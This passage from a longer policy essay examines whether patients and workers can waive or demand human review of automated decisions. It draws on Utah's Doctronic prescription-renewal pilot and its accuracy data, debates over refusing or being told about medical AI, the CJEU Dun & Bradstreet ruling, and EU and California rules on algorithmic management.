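One objection to the first step is that the law often refuses to honour waivers. In most countries the driver can't buy his pills without a prescription, even if he is a pharmacologist and knows the risks. Anyone who would let him waive the doctor's review has to explain why he may not waive the prescription too. Jessica Flanigan would let him waive both, and defends a right to self-medicate in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). A more cautious answer is that a patient who skips the doctor still gets a check, because the software asks about side effects and other medicines. But then the case for the waiver depends partly on how good the software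 is.

The second step is true less often than patients may think, because many reviews also protect other people, as a doctor's check of the driver's heart would.

### Reasons to overrule a waiver

The driver knows better than anyone how bad three weeks without his pills would be for him, but he probably doesn't know how much a doctor's check would help. Let d be the amount by which review lowers the chance of a harmful renewal, H how bad that harm would be, and c how bad the wait would be for him. It makes sense for him to skip the review if c is greater than d × H. Suppose review would prevent harm to one patient in 200, and he considers the harm as bad as 100 days without his pills. The review is then worth a wait of only half a day, so he should skip it. If the harm were 100 times worse, the review would be worth a wait of 50 days, so he should see the doctor.

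If he doesn't know d and H, the company could tell him and ask a few questions to check that he has understood. This doesn't help much if the company has no reliable estimate of d, as is likely when the software is new. People do consent to unknown risks in medical trials, but they know that they are in a trial, and somebody is watching for harm.

Pressure is another reason to doubt a waiver. A patient who can't afford a doctor may choose the software only because it is cheap, but banning the software wouldn't help her, since she still couldn't afford the doctor. The worry is more serious when one company controls both options. An insurer that offers a decision by software today or by a doctor in three weeks may have created the wait by hiring too few doctors. Instead of forbidding waivers, a regulator could limit the difference in price or waiting time, though other people would pay for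 this. If a renewal costs $4 by software and $39 with a doctor, and a tenth of patients choose the doctor, a single price would have to be $7.50.

People who waive review can also make it harder for others to get. Suppose a rural clinic spends $200,000 a year on a doctor who handles 10,000 renewals, or $20 each. If 9,000 of those patients switch to software, the clinic has to charge the remaining 1,000 patients $200 each, find other work for her or let her go. The patients who switched may each have chosen well for themselves, but those who wanted a doctor can no longer afford one. Stopping the waivers for this reason wouldn't be paternalism, because it would protect other people. But it would make 9,000 people use a service they don't want, and a public subsidy for the doctor might be fairer.

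A hard paternalist would overrule the driver even if he were informed and under no pressure. Defenders of this view can point to seat belts, which most countries require although they mainly protect the wearer. Wearing a seat belt is almost no inconvenience and can save the wearer's life. A ten-minute check by a doctor that could prevent a fatal mistake would be similar, but a check that keeps the driver from his medicine for three weeks would not.

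### Utah's prescription pilot

A programme in Utah raises these questions in practice. State law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but Utah can temporarily waive its rules to test AI products. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the company to renew prescriptions by software. The public learned of the programme in January 2026.

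A patient first proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software compares this with a national pharmacy database. It then asks why he takes the drug, whether it works, whether he has new symptoms or side effects, and what else he takes. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes him to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose. As in insurance, a wrong approval can hurt the patient, who may go on taking a drug that no longer suits him.

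The agreement lists 192 drugs, including medicines for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) says pain drugs are also left out, but the list includes ibuprofen and several other painkillers.

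Doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The agreement sets 250 as a single total, although Becker's Hospital Review reports 250 for each class of medication. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. At every stage, patients can ask for a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from software and can refer it to a doctor.

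Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors, so a patient who has to book a visit to get a human pays almost ten times as much.

### How accurate the software is

Doctronic told the state that its software's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 cases. The cases were urgent-care consultations, where a doctor has to work out what is wrong with someone today. Renewing a prescription depends more on noticing what has changed since the last one. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) adds that the company's own scientists wrote the study and nobody had independently reviewed it. A patient who relied on the 99.2% figure to decide whether to skip the doctor would not be well informed.

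Results from the pilot's first five months are more relevant. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information on the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. For 1,000 requests, these percentages would mean roughly the following.

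| What the software did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor wanted more information, the second would renew | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor would renew yet | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor agreed that this was right | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

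If doctors stopped reviewing renewals in advance, between 22 and 65 patients in 1,000 would get a renewal that at least one doctor would have held back. Most would probably come to no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the reported disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate" and said neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident.

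The figures may overstate how well the software performed. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each case on the information that the software had collected. A second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first ones approved, they would probably have questioned some of them.

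A small pilot is also likely to miss rare, serious harms. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 seriously harms the patient. If 250 patients each get one renewal, the chance that nobody suffers such harm is about 78%. With 1,250 patients, it is still about 29%. A clean record in the early stages would therefore be weak evidence about the harms patients fear most.

The software may also change. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help the 87 patients for whom it was overcautious, but the software might then approve renewals for some of the 193 it correctly sent to a doctor. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without scrutiny comparable to what it first received. Patients would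 then be waiving review of a system that doctors had never tested in its current form.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started. In a letter of April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the programme to be suspended immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this judgment patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for physician oversight.

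The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the programme therefore already met the standard of care. This answers the demand for an immediate halt, but not the objection to renewals without a doctor, which the programme is designed to allow eventually. Officials did say that the software would have to show consistent safety before each reduction in physician review.

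The state made its better argument in its May memorandum, which compares the software with ordinary practice instead of an ideal doctor. Clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. A pharmacist in Utah can already give an emergency refill, for up to 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The memorandum concedes that the comparison is limited, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know him. It also concedes that a full medical record helps most with long-term illness, which the pilot is for.

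The memorandum claims that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which such records would matter most. This is hard to believe, because the memorandum itself says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also proposes that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file, answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and see a physician after about 90 days.

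For most other drugs, the memorandum recommends something close to an explicit waiver. On the patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would have to recommend that he let it retrieve his medical records or accept a free video appointment with a doctor. He could decline both, but the company would record why. A free appointment removes much of the pressure of the $39 price. The recorded reasons would also help distinguish patients who choose to decline, for example to protect their privacy, from those who have no records to retrieve because they have no previous doctor.

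The patient could also waive more than he realised. He may be happy to do without a doctor's review but not to give up compensation if the software harms him. Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Yet Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company has malpractice insurance that holds the software to a physician's standard. Utah proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

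### Whom the safeguards protect

The agreement doesn't say whom each safeguard is for, but most have an obvious beneficiary.

| Safeguard | Whom it mainly protects | Could the patient waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| No controlled substances | The patient, and anyone who might misuse drugs passed on or sold | No |
| No short courses of antibiotics | The patient, and later patients who would face resistant bacteria | No |
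| Identity and prescription checks | People whose names or prescriptions someone else might use | No |
| Doctor's review of the first 250 patients | Those patients, and later ones who rely on the results | Only their own part |
| Later sampling of renewals | Later patients | No |
| Questions and visits for blood thinners | The patient | Yes, in principle |
| Right to ask for a doctor | The patient | Yes, by not asking |
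| Pharmacist's power to refer a renewal | Mainly the patient | Yes, for his own sake |
| Protection of the named prescriber from discipline | The prescriber | Not the patient's to waive |
| Doctronic's promise to cover claims against the state's agencies | The state | Not the patient's to waive |

Early reviews protect the patient whose prescription the doctor checks, and they also test the software for later patients. If impatient patients could opt out, the state would learn less, and what it learned would be mostly about patients who worry more. It therefore has a reason to insist on review during the trial, even for someone who is competent, informed and in a hurry. That reason weakens as evidence accumulates, and reviewing a random sample may later be enough.

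The table also depends on the drug. The list includes cyclobenzaprine and tizanidine, muscle relaxants that can cause drowsiness. A truck driver who skips a doctor's questions about them puts other road users at risk, but skipping questions about his heartburn medicine does not.

According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello points out that someone who no longer visits a doctor for renewals also loses a chance of preventive care. Patients may overlook this loss. A doctor who sees the driver about his pills might notice a suspicious mole. The driver can waive that chance too, but only if someone has reminded him that a visit includes more than the renewal.

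### Where the pilot stands

In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal in the Utah programme before it reached the pharmacy, although people often describe the programme as AI prescribing without doctors. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot in its first phase after seven months. So there are no results yet for prescribing without a doctor's approval, the arrangement that the waiver argument is about. The state has started an independent evaluation and formed a joint working group with the medical board. The original agreement ran for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the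 list.

Utah has gone further with a second company, Nolla Health, whose software has written first-time prescriptions for acne since October 5. The software can prescribe only eight creams and gels, to adults with mild or moderate acne. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and prescriptions for the next 400 weekly, after they are issued. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla met with the licensing board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

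If the aim is to respect patients' choices, it is better to start offering software decisions for acne than for blood thinners. The likely harms of acne treatment are redness and peeling, which patients can understand, notice and end by stopping the cream. A patient who chooses the software for acne can easily change his mind, but a patient on blood thinners who has had a stroke can't easily undo the harm by doing so.

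### Where there is no doctor to ask

Mandatory review protects a patient only if someone is available to do it. Doctronic's proposal to Utah says that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and the May memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. In many poorer countries the shortage is much worse, and mandatory review can leave patients there with no treatment.

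Suppose 1,000 people in a remote district need treatment, and the only doctor has time for 300 of them. Of the patients she treats, 95% do well, compared with 85% of those treated by software alone and 20% of those who get no treatment. If she has to approve every treatment, 425 people do well: 285 of her patients and 140 of the 700 she can't reach. If the software instead treats people by itself but passes 28% of cases to her, as Doctronic's does, 878 people do well: 266 of her 280 patients and 612 of the other 720.

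To justify this, the software only has to be better than nothing, not as good as the doctor. Some software might not be. If only 15% of the patients it treated did well, the total would fall to 374, and the district would be better off with mandatory review. The benefit is also easy to exaggerate. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, but many of those patients have a valid prescription and forget the pills, can't afford them or don't want them. About three months into the pilot, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

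The law can also make a patient's consent insufficient. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling, including profiles of someone's health. It makes exceptions for contracts and for laws or codes of conduct that contain safeguards, but unlike the GDPR, it has no separate exception for consent. In a district without a doctor, a patient's agreement may therefore not be enough to authorise the only care available.

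Some people would still insist that every patient be able to reach a human. That is compatible with the example above if patients can ask for the doctor and the software sends her the difficult cases, but not if she has to sign every decision. Even the weaker version requires someone to be available to respond. Doctronic says it has more than 100 doctors in Utah who see patients by video. Where no such network exists, a button marked "ask a doctor" reassures people without helping them, and a health ministry would do better to say plainly which cases a nurse or a distant doctor can take.

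Accepting software because there are no doctors could make the shortage permanent, since a government that can point to cheap software may feel less need to train and hire doctors. Patients who need treatment today can't be expected to go without it to keep up pressure on the government, so the answer has to be a commitment to hire doctors, not a ban on the software.

### Refusing the machine

Some patients want the opposite, a doctor without the software. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to this in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020). They give three grounds:

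- Physicians help patients to form preferences and values and to act on them.
- AI systems can be biased and opaque.
- Patients can have rational concerns about what AI will do to healthcare and society in future.

The first ground is a good reason to want a conversation with a doctor but a weaker reason to keep software out of the diagnosis, because a doctor can use an AI's reading of a scan and still discuss at length what the patient wants to do about it. Bias and opacity are good reasons to refuse a system that nobody has tested on patients like oneself. But doctors can be biased and opaque too, and this reason for refusing would disappear if the software proved fairer than they are.

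Unlike the first two, the third ground has nothing to do with the patient's own care. A patient might agree that the software would diagnose her better and still refuse it, because she fears that hospitals will come to depend on a few companies. Her refusal resembles a boycott. It will hardly change anything by itself, but neither will one vote, and we don't usually think people need to show that their vote will matter before they may cast it.

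In his reply, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence?* (2020), Iñigo de Miguel Beriain accepts the right but doesn't think it should depend on whether the patient's concerns are rational, since hospitals would then have to judge people's ideologies and religious beliefs. He bases it on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead. This seems right, because hospitals already respect a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion without judging the religious beliefs behind it.

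He also limits the right. It does not apply if honoring it would require a doctor to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, cost too much, or deprive other patients of adequate care. These limits matter because a patient who refuses AI usually wants an alternative rather than no care at all. If she wants a human to do the same work, someone has to pay for that person's time.

Breast screening gives an idea of how much work refusals could add. In the Swedish trial described earlier, AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44.2%. If a tenth of women refused AI and had two radiologists read their mammograms instead, total reading would be about 8% higher than if everyone accepted it. A screening programme could probably manage that. If half refused, it would be about 40% higher, and other women might have to wait longer for their results. On de Miguel Beriain's view, the right to refuse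 could therefore last only as long as few people use it.

A hospital could charge patients who refuse AI for the extra work, or make them wait. But patients without the money or time would then have to accept it. Refusals also benefit other people, because they keep some doctors in practice at working without AI, and this is a reason not to make the patients who refuse bear the whole burden.

### What patients say they want

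Surveys suggest that most patients want a doctor in charge, although fewer object to AI as such. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 58% viewed AI in healthcare favourably, but about 73% preferred that a physician lead the decision. In the United States, Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 adults for *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI in Their Own Health Care* (2023). The focus groups mentioned earlier took a similar view, but there were only 15 of them.

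Accuracy isn't the only reason people are reluctant to let a machine decide. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports a study in which more than 200 business students were offered a free stress assessment. When a doctor was to do it, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when a computer was to do it, although the two were described as equally accurate. The paper attributes such resistance to a belief that machines neglect what is unique about a person.

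None of this shows that review should be compulsory. If 73% of patients want a physician to lead, a hospital has a good reason to make that the default, but the other 27% may have thought about it just as carefully. People's survey answers can also differ from what they do when the software is cheap and available at midnight. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts", though people who dislike the idea wouldn't have tried it.

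Preferences also depend on how the choice is presented. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 Americans to imagine choosing between a clinic that used AI and a human specialist, and 53% chose the human. More people chose AI if their doctor explained that it had proved more accurate, as one would hope of an informed choice. But more also chose it if the doctor merely presented it as the established and easy option. A deployer can therefore reduce requests for a human without lying to anyone or charging more for the doctor.

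## Review at the affected person's request

Someone who is happy to let software decide may want a person to review the decision if it goes against him. A deployer can allow for this by letting the software decide and offering a human review to anyone who asks. Reviewers can then spend their time on people who think something went wrong. Britain's new rules on automated decisions work roughly this way for ordinary data.

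Suppose the law let an insurer's software refuse the truck driver's scan by itself. A right to human review would do little for him unless he was told that software had refused it and given an explanation specific enough to show him what to dispute. The reviewer would also have to be free to reach a different answer, and would have to decide before his heart got worse. If she agreed with him, the insurer would have to approve the scan, or repay him if he had already bought one.

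### Deciding what patients need to know

In a survey cited in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), 63% of American adults said it was very true that they would want to be notified about the use of AI in their care. But a patient's care can involve dozens of AI tools. Stanford professor Michelle Mello and her colleagues caution that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

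In 2025 Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that hospitals consider each tool's risk of causing physical harm and whether the patient could act on the information. *Consent All the Way Down*, a commentary critical of the proposal, explains how the two factors combine.

| | The patient can do little | The patient can act |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Neither notice nor consent | Notification |
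| **High risk** | Notification | Consent |

A patient can opt out of the tool or behave differently. Someone who knows that AI drafted an email from her doctor may question an odd sentence in it. A daughter who knows that AI summarised her mother's nursing notes may check the summary and alert the next nurse. Mello and colleagues recommend notifying people in both cases.

The relevant risk is what remains after a clinician has checked the output. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If clinicians catch 90% of them, five reach patients, and the hospital might reasonably call the risk low. If they catch 58%, as physicians did when the heart-sound AI was always wrong, 21 reach patients. If they catch only 15.8%, as junior clinicians did when looking for false statements by GPT-4o, 42 reach patients. The same tool could therefore need no disclosure in one hospital and a notice or consent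 in another.

*Consent All the Way Down* objects that Mello and colleagues rely on this human check even though they concede that automation bias and lack of time can defeat it. The commentary calls this reasoning circular, which is too strong, because a hospital that knows its clinicians miss errors can rate the tool as riskier. Its doubt that hospitals have this knowledge is more convincing. It cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that can't measure a risk may be tempted to call it low, because it then doesn't have to tell patients anything.

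The commentary also finds it inconsistent to treat patients as too overloaded to hear about every tool while relying on them to catch errors in AI-written notes. A hospital could avoid this by mentioning AI only where a patient's attention would help most, but the daughter may not know what a correct nursing note looks like. The commentary favors an intermediary expert enough to assess these tools on behalf of many patients, though it admits that none exists in healthcare yet.

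Disclosure can also make patients worse off. They tend to find AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' own, but rate the same messages much lower once they learn that AI was involved. If they refuse a better tool because it uses AI, they get worse care. Telling people about the tool only when it has contributed to an adverse decision would avoid most of this harm, because they couldn't refuse it before it had a chance to help them.

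### Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose

Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that a doctor does nothing wrong by using machine learning software without telling the patient. He rejects four arguments for disclosure, and considers only tools that advise a clinician and stop learning before they go into use.

The argument from risk is that patients should decide whether to accept the danger, because the software can be biased or fail on unfamiliar patients. Hatherley replies that if a tool is that unreliable, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it rather than ask patients to bear the risk. He adds that nobody requires doctors to disclose their own biases, which also harm patients.

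The argument from rights is that patients can't exercise Ploug and Holm's right to refuse AI if they don't know it is being used. Hatherley thinks that right is far too broad. If rational worries about society's future entitled people to refuse AI, they would also entitle people to refuse managed care, the American system in which insurers control which treatment they pay for. He says patients plainly have no right to refuse managed care.

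Others argue that the use of AI is material to consent, meaning that a reasonable patient would consider it relevant. Hatherley disagrees, comparing the software to a journal article or a doctor's experience with her last 30 patients, which she doesn't have to mention even though they influence her advice. He also denies that patients' preferences can determine what she must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might withdraw consent if they learned that their doctor was gay, but the doctor wouldn't have to tell them.

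Some worry that values built into software will influence a choice that belongs partly to the patient. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who knows which values are built into the software can still discuss the options properly.

He also fears that hospitals will use disclosure to defend themselves. If a badly tested tool harms a patient, the hospital can point out that it told her about the tool. This is a good reason not to accept a notice as a substitute for testing.

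Hatherley is persuasive about routine medical advice, but refusals are different. A patient can ask her doctor why she recommends a treatment, but the truck driver has never met anyone at the firm that refused his scan. Knowing that software made the decision would help him guess what went wrong, such as a test result that never reached the file. He would also need to know this to get a review where the right to one exists only because the decision was automated, as under Article 22 of the GDPR. He wouldn't need to know it to appeal under American health insurance, where patients can appeal against doctors' refusals too.

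### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

A true explanation can still be useless to someone who wants to object to a decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated their credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least a proper reason why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this ruling wasn't sure what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice.

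According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated*, the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much people may learn about the logic behind a credit score. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

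Suppose a company offers a contract to applicants who score at least 60 points, and one applicant scores 50. She would have had 12 more points if she had lived at her address for two years, and 25 more without an unpaid debt on her file. If the company tells her both facts, she can reply that she has lived there for six years, or that the debt belongs to somebody with the same name. Either correction would get her the contract. If she has just moved and the company mentions only the address, she may wait two years when she could have had the debt removed in a week.

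A company can often choose among several true explanations of this kind, and has a reason to choose the one easiest to defend. A better rule would require the company to list every change that alone would have reversed the decision, at least when there are only a few. Even then, the applicant wouldn't learn whether people with 50 points really fail to pay their bills, and an audit is a better way to find that out than a letter to one customer.

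The court also limited the use of trade secrets, which SCHUFA had cited when it withheld details of its method. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. The ruling helps people who persist, but few would go to court over a €10 contract.

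### A second opinion from another machine

An explanation may convince a patient that her diagnosis is doubtful without telling her what the right one is. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that health services should have to provide an independent opinion to patients whose diagnosis involved AI. Their argument has five premises:

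1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate and biased decisions.
3. Other rights, such as informed consent and the right to refuse AI, protect patients less effectively than a second opinion.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.
5. There is no compelling reason against introducing the right.

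The third premise is interesting because Ploug and Holm had earlier defended a right to refuse AI. They now point out that a patient who refuses avoids the software's mistakes but loses its benefits and doesn't help correct the mistakes. As the software improves, she gives up more by refusing and will feel more pressure to accept. A second opinion lets her use the software and still have its answer checked.

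Doctors also make harmful mistakes, but Ploug and Holm give several reasons to single out AI. A doctor can explain her reasoning in a way that suits the patient, and can change her mind if the patient challenges it. Software that no longer learns gives the same answer to the same data every time, so asking it again is pointless. Doctors who work with AI may also defer to it and gradually lose the skill to diagnose without it. These reasons suggest that patients need the right more when AI is involved, but not that they need it only then. Ploug and Holm accept that a loss of skill among doctors could strengthen the case for a general right.

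Ploug and Holm think that another AI system could give the second opinion, provided that it is substantially independent of the first. If AI becomes more accurate than physicians, a physician's opinion could be the less reliable of the two. Physicians' time is also expensive, and a physician whose colleagues mostly rely on AI probably does too. Ploug and Holm see advantages in letting patients choose between a physician and an AI system, since some will trust a physician more or want a fuller explanation, but they think the evidence may eventually favour offering only AI.

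Researchers still need to work out what makes one system independent of another. Suppose two systems each correctly diagnose 900 of the same 1,000 patients. If their errors are unrelated, the second system would correct about 90 of the first one's 100 errors. But if the developers trained both on similar records, the systems might share 60 errors, and the second would correct only 40.

The second system also contradicts 90 of the first system's correct answers if their errors are unrelated, and 40 if they have 60 errors in common. So when two equally accurate systems disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The patient learns from the disagreement that she needs another test, or a doctor who can examine her, but not which diagnosis to believe.

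In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three colleagues proposed a longer list of rights for patients whose diagnosis or treatment plan comes from AI. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, patients should be able to:

- request an explanation;
- give or withdraw consent;
- seek a second opinion;
- refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without their consent.

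The last would protect someone if, for example, a program searched their public social media posts for signs of depression. Ploug and his colleagues think the EU's AI Act concentrates on making systems safe and neglects patients' different preferences about accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care. In the 2023 paper, Ploug and Holm call risk-based regulation fundamentally paternalistic because it sets which risks are acceptable without input from the people who bear them. They still consider such regulation necessary, since patients can't be expected to check everything themselves.

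Insurance appeals need independent reviewers too. Under US federal rules for employers' health plans, the person who decides an appeal must not be the person who refused the request or a subordinate of that person, and must not defer to the refusal. The reviewer also needs more information than the software's summary.

### Losing work to an algorithm

In employment law, some human reviews happen automatically and others only when a worker requests them. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024), which protects people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, requires both. California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires a human check before some dismissals but gives workers no right to a new review afterwards.

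The table draws on the directive, and on the California text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| What the worker needs | EU Platform Work Directive | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the first decision | A human must decide to restrict, suspend or end an account | A human must corroborate discipline or dismissal based primarily on software |
| Notice | Information about the automated systems in use | A separate written notice, if the employer relied primarily on software |
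| Explanation | Reasons, and a contact person who can discuss them | A contact person and, on request, a description of the worker's own data |
| Fresh review | On request | None |
| Deadline | A written reply to a challenge within two weeks | None for answering requests |
| Remedy | Correction, or compensation if correction is impossible | $500 penalty per violation; the authorities can also seek court orders and punitive damages |
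| In force | Once a country has put it into national law, due by December 2, 2026 | From July 1, 2027 |

Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) explains that the directive's rights to an explanation and a review cover decisions that algorithms take or support. A platform therefore can't avoid these rights by adding a person to the process, though it might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way. The directive makes an exception for "business users", who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform in a commercial or professional capacity and come under a separate EU regulation. This exception is narrower than the one National Law Review reports, which denies the explanation to independent contractors. Some self-employed couriers may not be business users, and the rule that a human must decide to close an account has no such exception.

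California bans employers from relying "solely" on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on it "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, and they may not use any output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer may check the output against personnel files, witness interviews or the worker's own work, but doesn't have to look beyond the data the software used or speak to the worker. If a warehouse scanner failed to record half of a worker's parcels, the reviewer could confirm the low score from the same faulty data.

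The law also doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer could say that the software was only one factor among several and send no notice. An employer shown in court or at an official hearing to have used such software has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This helps, but a worker who gets no notice may never suspect there is anything to investigate.

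Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It covered hiring, promotion and other decisions, protected independent contractors, and usually required notice before an employer used the software, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. HR Dive reports that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools, an objection similar to Mello's worry about telling patients everything. A notice sent with a dismissal is easier to justify, since people then have a reason to read it. Leaving out contractors is a more serious loss, because many app drivers and couriers are officially self-employed.

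In most of the EU, the directive's protections don't apply yet either. Some countries had adopted parts of the directive by the deadline, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put all of it into national law, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take countries that missed the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. Meanwhile, a courier generally can't rely on a directive against a private company, though the GDPR still applies.

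### Reviewing every case or only disputed ones

Suppose a delivery company's software flags 1,000 couriers for fraud, 100 of them wrongly. If staff check every flag using the same data as the software, they might clear 30 of the innocent couriers. If staff check only when a courier asks, perhaps 20 of the innocent couriers come forward. These couriers can explain what happened, so staff clear 16 of them.

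| Arrangement | Innocent couriers cleared | Innocent couriers who lose their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic review | 30 | 70 |
| Review on request | 16 | 84 |
| Automatic review, then review on request | 41 | 59 |

In the last row, 14 of the 70 couriers whom the automatic review missed ask for another look, and staff clear 11 of them. With review on request alone, staff would handle 65 cases instead of 1,000 if 45 of the 900 guilty couriers also asked. It would also clear more innocent people than automatic review if at least 38 of the 100 innocent couriers asked. A company that wants to rely on requests should make asking as easy as possible and count how many people do it.

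Delay also matters, because a courier who earns €600 a week and cannot work during a two-week review loses €1,200 even if he wins. The company could let him keep working, but that is risky if it suspects him of assaulting a customer. In that case it could suspend him and repay his lost earnings if he turns out to be innocent, since otherwise it would lose little by wrongly suspending him.

### How many people appeal

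Americans seldom use their right to have a health insurer's refusal reviewed. KFF, a health research organisation, has published broader figures than the appeal rates alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit, which are one side's account of one program. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of Medicare Advantage plans' refusals of prior authorization, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. People insured through the federal website HealthCare.gov appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reconsidered.

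Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, so these percentages work out to about 374,000 appeals and 306,000 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million refusals. Even if only 11% of those would have been reversed on appeal, more patients missed a reversal than got one.

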